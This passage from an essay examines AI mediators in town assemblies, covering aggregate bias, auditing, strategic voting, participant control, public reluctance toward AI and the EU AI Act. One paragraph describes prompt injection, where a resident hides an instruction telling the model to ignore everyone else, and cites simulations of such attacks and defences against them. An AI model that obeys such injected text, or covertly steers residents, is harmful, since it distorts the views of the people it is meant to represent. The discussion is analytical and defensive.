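- **Level 4:** binding processes start automatically when a stated condition occurs.
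- **Level 5:** the public also controls when and how such processes take place.

The framework concerns decisions about AI, but it also applies to a town meeting. An ordinary consultation is at level 1. The council can ask a leading question and ignore the answer, so even a perfectly fair mediator does little to limit it. Choosing the mediator and its rules is a decision about how the process works, so residents would fully control that choice only at level 5. A council could take a smaller step by letting an assembly vote on its mediator at the first session. The paper warns against handing over power too early, because a badly run process could bind everyone to a poor decision.

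### One model in a hundred assemblies

Suppose 100 towns hold assemblies on closing their centres, each with its own human facilitator. A typical facilitator's lean moves the final vote by 5 percentage points in a random direction. Many of these leans cancel out, so the average result across the towns will typically be off by only half a point (5 divided by the square root of 100). Now suppose every town uses the same AI model, which moves the vote 2 points towards closure. The model distorts each vote less than a typical facilitator does, but all in the same direction, so the average is off by 2 points instead of half a point. A national government that read all 100 reports would overestimate support for closures.

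This comparison assumes that the facilitators' leans are unrelated. If most facilitators trained with the same few organisations and came to share a 2-point lean, they would distort the average as much as the model does.

A mediator's bias can also grow within a group. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who exchange opinions through a biased AI system, and studies how the bias grows as they respond to one another. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose each resident's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, is one-fifth their original view and four-fifths the average of what the others appear to say. If the AI makes every message sound 1 point more favourable to closure, average opinion rises by 0.8 points after the first exchange, by 1.44 after the second and eventually by 4. For a bias *b* and a weight *w* on other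 people's views, the final shift is

*b* × *w* / (1 − *w*).

The shift exceeds the original bias whenever people give more weight to others' views than to their own starting view. One evening allows only a few exchanges, but a platform that reworded messages for months would produce nearly the full shift.

Defenders of a single system reply that it is easier to audit and correct. Auditors can run one model repeatedly on the same discussion, with the sides swapped. If the measured lean has a standard deviation of 20 points across runs, they need about 800 runs for a good chance of detecting a true lean of 2 points. This is feasible with software, but no human facilitator will chair 800 comparable meetings. When the developer corrects a fault, every town that uses the system benefits. Tessler and colleagues suggest tracking measures of bias across a mediator's versions and deployments.

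The reply is sound if someone with access to the model the towns actually use audits it, and repeats the audit when the developer changes the model. Recorded or simulated discussions also cannot show how real people would have reacted to a different mediator. An audit that only the developer may order does little for non-domination, because the towns still depend on the developer's goodwill. They would need the right to demand an audit and to stop using the model if it fails.

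### Participants who game the system

Participants can misuse their influence too. The Habermas Machine assumes that people state their views sincerely, as its makers acknowledge. The example of the five residents who scored three draft statements shows what can happen when people don't. The residents' honest scores gave 23 points to A (full closure), 28 to B (weekend closure) and 20 to C (an open centre), so the group adopts B if the highest total wins.

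Residents 1, 2 and 3 slightly prefer A. If two of them pretend to hate B and give it 1 instead of 6, its total falls to 18 and A wins. Residents 4 and 5, who prefer C, might do the same and give B 1 instead of 5. B would then fall to 20, level with C, and A, the option they like least, would win with 23.

Rankings remove the advantage of exaggerating scores but do not prevent manipulation. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voters can sometimes manipulate any voting rule under which at least three options can win, unless one person dictates the result. Tessler and colleagues add that people might learn to manipulate the machine through repeated use, even without understanding how it works. One opportunity is the critique round, where minorities had more than proportional influence on the revised statements. A resident who basically likes a draft might therefore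 gain by writing as an aggrieved opponent.

A participant can also address the model directly, for example by writing a paragraph about parking that contains a hidden instruction to ignore everyone else. This is called prompt injection. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks using data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment, and examined defences that combine detecting injections, putting opinions into a structured form and further training. Simulations can show what an attacker could achieve, but they can't show how many residents would attempt an attack.

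Defences against dishonesty can give the organiser power over which opinions count. Software can safely remove commands addressed to the model, because they are not opinions about the town centre. Filtering out insincere opinions is far more dangerous, because it would let the organiser discard an angry but honest paragraph as strategic. Conversation is a better check, because a neighbour can ask a resident why a weekend closure would be intolerable.

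### Five tests of control

The ideal of non-domination is easier to apply as a list of things participants should be able to do: correct how the mediator represents them, see its instructions, reject its output, appeal to a person and do without the AI. Existing systems allow only some of these.

Some researchers already publish their systems' instructions, including those who built the chatbot for private reflection before a discussion. Stanford's speaking queue is more open, because participants can check its rules during the discussion. DeepMind has published the Habermas Machine's questions and data, but much of the machine's behaviour comes from training, so a list of instructions cannot reveal it. For a trained system, organisers should also publish what it wrote in test discussions, including those with the sides swapped.

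Participants can criticise the Habermas Machine's winning draft, which gives them some ability to correct how it represents them. But they have no say over the predictions used to eliminate most drafts. Tessler and colleagues propose making these predictions visible and correctable, and having the system ask a clarifying question when it is unsure what somebody would prefer. Polis gives participants less help when a moderator rejects their statement, because it doesn't tell them about the rejection.

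The Habermas Machine always returns a statement, although its makers say that people may reject what it proposes. An organiser could give people a way to reject every statement by adding "none of these speaks for us" to the ballot and deciding beforehand how many such votes would block publication. If one vote were enough, a single resident could block a statement that everyone else accepts. Requiring a majority would mean that residents 4 and 5 could never block a text they both reject.

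An appeal needs somebody to hear it. Cambridge's consultation on its design code partly met this requirement, because its second round let residents tell council staff if their point had disappeared. The autonomous mode that Tessler and colleagues imagine for groups without a human facilitator would not meet it unless the organisers appointed someone to hear appeals. Council staff should not hear complaints about the council, which may favour a particular outcome, so appeals should go to a panel that the council cannot dismiss and that includes both supporters and opponents of the closure.

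Participants can easily ignore the AI when it only offers advice. In the experiment on gun regulation, they could disregard GPT-3's suggestions and send their own words. But when the AI runs the meeting, a resident who refuses to use it cannot take part. Organisers could offer both human and automated moderation and let people choose, since groups with each reached similar results in the Finnish Citizens' Parliament. But people who distrust AI would then mostly meet one another, and each group would be less varied.

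### The people an AI puts off

Some people will choose not to take part in deliberation that uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) measured this reluctance in a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, matched to the adult population by age, gender, region and education. In February 2025, each respondent read about six tasks from a list of twelve, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or detecting disruption. The researchers described three of the six, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done by people. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

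| | Average rating | Change when an AI did the task |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | 3.95 | −0.30 |
| Expected quality | 4.16 | −0.29 |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". The effect is clearly more than chance, but modest. Interest falls by about 15% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary, and expected quality falls by about 22% of one.

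The penalty depends strongly on what people think of AI. It is an estimated 0.30 points for someone who sees AI as averagely risky, 0.43 for someone who rates it one point riskier, and 0.17 for someone who rates it one point less risky. There was little or no penalty among people who see large benefits in AI, or who can imagine it having a personality or a sense of humour. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe this as a new deliberative divide that does not follow the familiar lines of education and income. Deliberation already attracts people who are interested in politics and enjoy thinking hard, and an AI mediator may also skew participation toward people who like AI.

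Respondents particularly disliked the use of AI to summarise, organise arguments and combine opinions, the tasks for which researchers have the highest hopes. They were about as happy with AI fact-checkers as with human ones. This comparison of tasks was exploratory, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a mediator becomes more acceptable by avoiding factual questions. People may see a summary of their own words as more personal than a factual ruling on shop takings.

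The survey measured reactions to a description, and experience may change them. In the more recent charity experiment, people who had tried an AI facilitator preferred having one. But they had already agreed to take part, so the experiment didn't measure the views of people who stayed away. The penalty matters when people are deciding whether to accept an invitation, before they have tried an AI mediator. Organisers could measure it directly by randomly assigning invitations to mention either an AI or a human mediator, then comparing who accepts. They would have to provide the mediator each invitation promised, because concealing the AI to improve attendance would fail the first test of control.

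### The people who were never in the room

Even an assembly that passes all five tests protects only its members. In her best-known objection to mini-publics, Cristina Lafont argues that if an assembly's recommendation settles a question, other citizens have to defer blindly to people they did not elect and cannot remove. The members mirrored the population when they arrived, but they have since heard evidence and changed their minds, so a resident who stayed at home has no particular reason to think they still speak for people like her.

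An AI mediator can add another layer of deference. Members of an ordinary assembly can explain to a neighbour how they reached their conclusion, but members who approved an AI's text may be able to explain only why they liked it, not where its wording came from or why they weren't shown other drafts.

Tessler and colleagues reply that digital deliberation can include far more of the people a decision affects. This helps, but if 1,000 of a town's 30,000 residents take part, 29,000 still do not. A stronger reply is that most assemblies only advise. An elected council makes the decision, and voters can remove the councillors, so nobody has to defer to the assembly.

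That reply weakens as assemblies gain power. At level 3, where the result is binding, members have more protection against a council that would ignore them, but people outside the assembly lose control over the decision because they no longer have an official they can vote out. A referendum on the recommendation would restore the public's control, but many of the voters would not have deliberated.

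Lafont wants mini-publics to inform and provoke public debate, not replace it. A mediator that served this purpose would write for residents who did not attend as well as those who did. It would report which evidence changed members' minds, which arguments failed to persuade them and what the losing side still believes, so that readers could give reasons for disagreeing with the assembly.

### Who owns the technology

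A broader criticism is that better mediators distract from what is wrong with mini-publics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Oleart and Palomo Hernández's critique of "technosolutionism", the habit of treating political problems as technical ones. They argue that it reinforces depoliticisation (taking conflict out of politics) and disintermediation (the loss of organisations between citizens and the state).

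In the town-centre meeting, for example, twelve people take part as individuals, with no traders' association, disability group or political party to argue for them, remember past promises or organise a protest if the council ignores the result. An AI mediator makes it easier to hold a thousand such meetings, but none of them gives the residents lasting collective power. A few large companies own most of the leading models, and they can sell deliberation as a product and use it to make their own decisions look democratic.

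Part of this criticism is hard to answer, because Anthropic consulted the public but kept the decision for itself. It asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system. According to *Democratic AI is Possible*, the company used the results to train a research model, but used only one of the resulting principles to train a model it released.

But the criticism does not show that mediators must work this way. *Democratic AI is Possible* argues that companies can bind themselves to public decisions, and that independent organisations can run the process, much as outside vendors supply voting systems. A town could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, so the developer could not alter it between meetings, though the town would still inherit whatever the developer had trained into the model.

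An AI mediator does not have to replace organised groups either. Tessler and colleagues suggest using one to help a party's members write their platform, or to help rival parties negotiate the wording of a law. In the town-centre case, the traders' association and the disability group could each use a mediator to work out their own position before they met. The critics' deeper claim is that democracy needs strong movements more than better meetings. That could be true however well a mediator works, but a council that has to decide about one street this year may still need the meeting.

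### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and two of its rules might apply to a mediator. The first, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans marketing or using AI systems in the EU whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

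A secret instruction to push residents towards the closure could count as a manipulative technique, but someone would have to show significant harm, which is difficult for an advisory vote about a street. A facilitator that unintentionally shifts a decision by repeating one person's proposal would almost certainly fall outside the ban. The Commission's guidance offers little help with political cases. European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited artificial intelligence practices under the AI Act* criticises it for lacking concrete examples about elections.

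The second rule classifies a system as high-risk if it is meant to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It exempts tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for scheduling campaign staff. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements including risk assessment and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not give a deliberation mediator as an example, but their reasoning suggests the following answers.

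| Use in the town | High-risk under this rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running an advisory meeting on the closure | No | There is no election or referendum |
| Giving neutral information before a local referendum | No | The purpose is to inform |
| Persuading voters to back the closure in that referendum | Yes | The purpose is to influence votes, and voters talk to the system |
| Telling each voter which option fits their views | Probably | It resembles the voting-advice tools that the guidelines include |

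The developer's stated purpose normally decides the matter, whatever the system's actual effect. The Commission says a system must aim at electoral influence, "not merely be incidentally capable of it". If a council turned a neutral mediator into a campaign tool, the Act would give the council the developer's duties.

European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) welcomes the draft's detailed examples but calls for clearer rules on general-purpose chatbots. The draft exempts chatbots with sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice, from the high-risk category. It implies but does not state that chatbots without such safeguards could be high-risk. This ambiguity matters to any town that builds its mediator on a general-purpose chatbot and uses it before a referendum.

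The high-risk requirements do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The requirements for the list that includes election systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The Commission plans to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026.

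Like the American executive order on "woke AI", the election rule depends heavily on intention, so it does little to limit the power of a well-meaning organiser. Even after December 2027, the rule probably won't cover most mediators of ordinary consultations. A council that wants to let residents inspect, correct, reject, appeal against or avoid its mediator will have to write those rights into the assembly's rules and its contract with the supplier.
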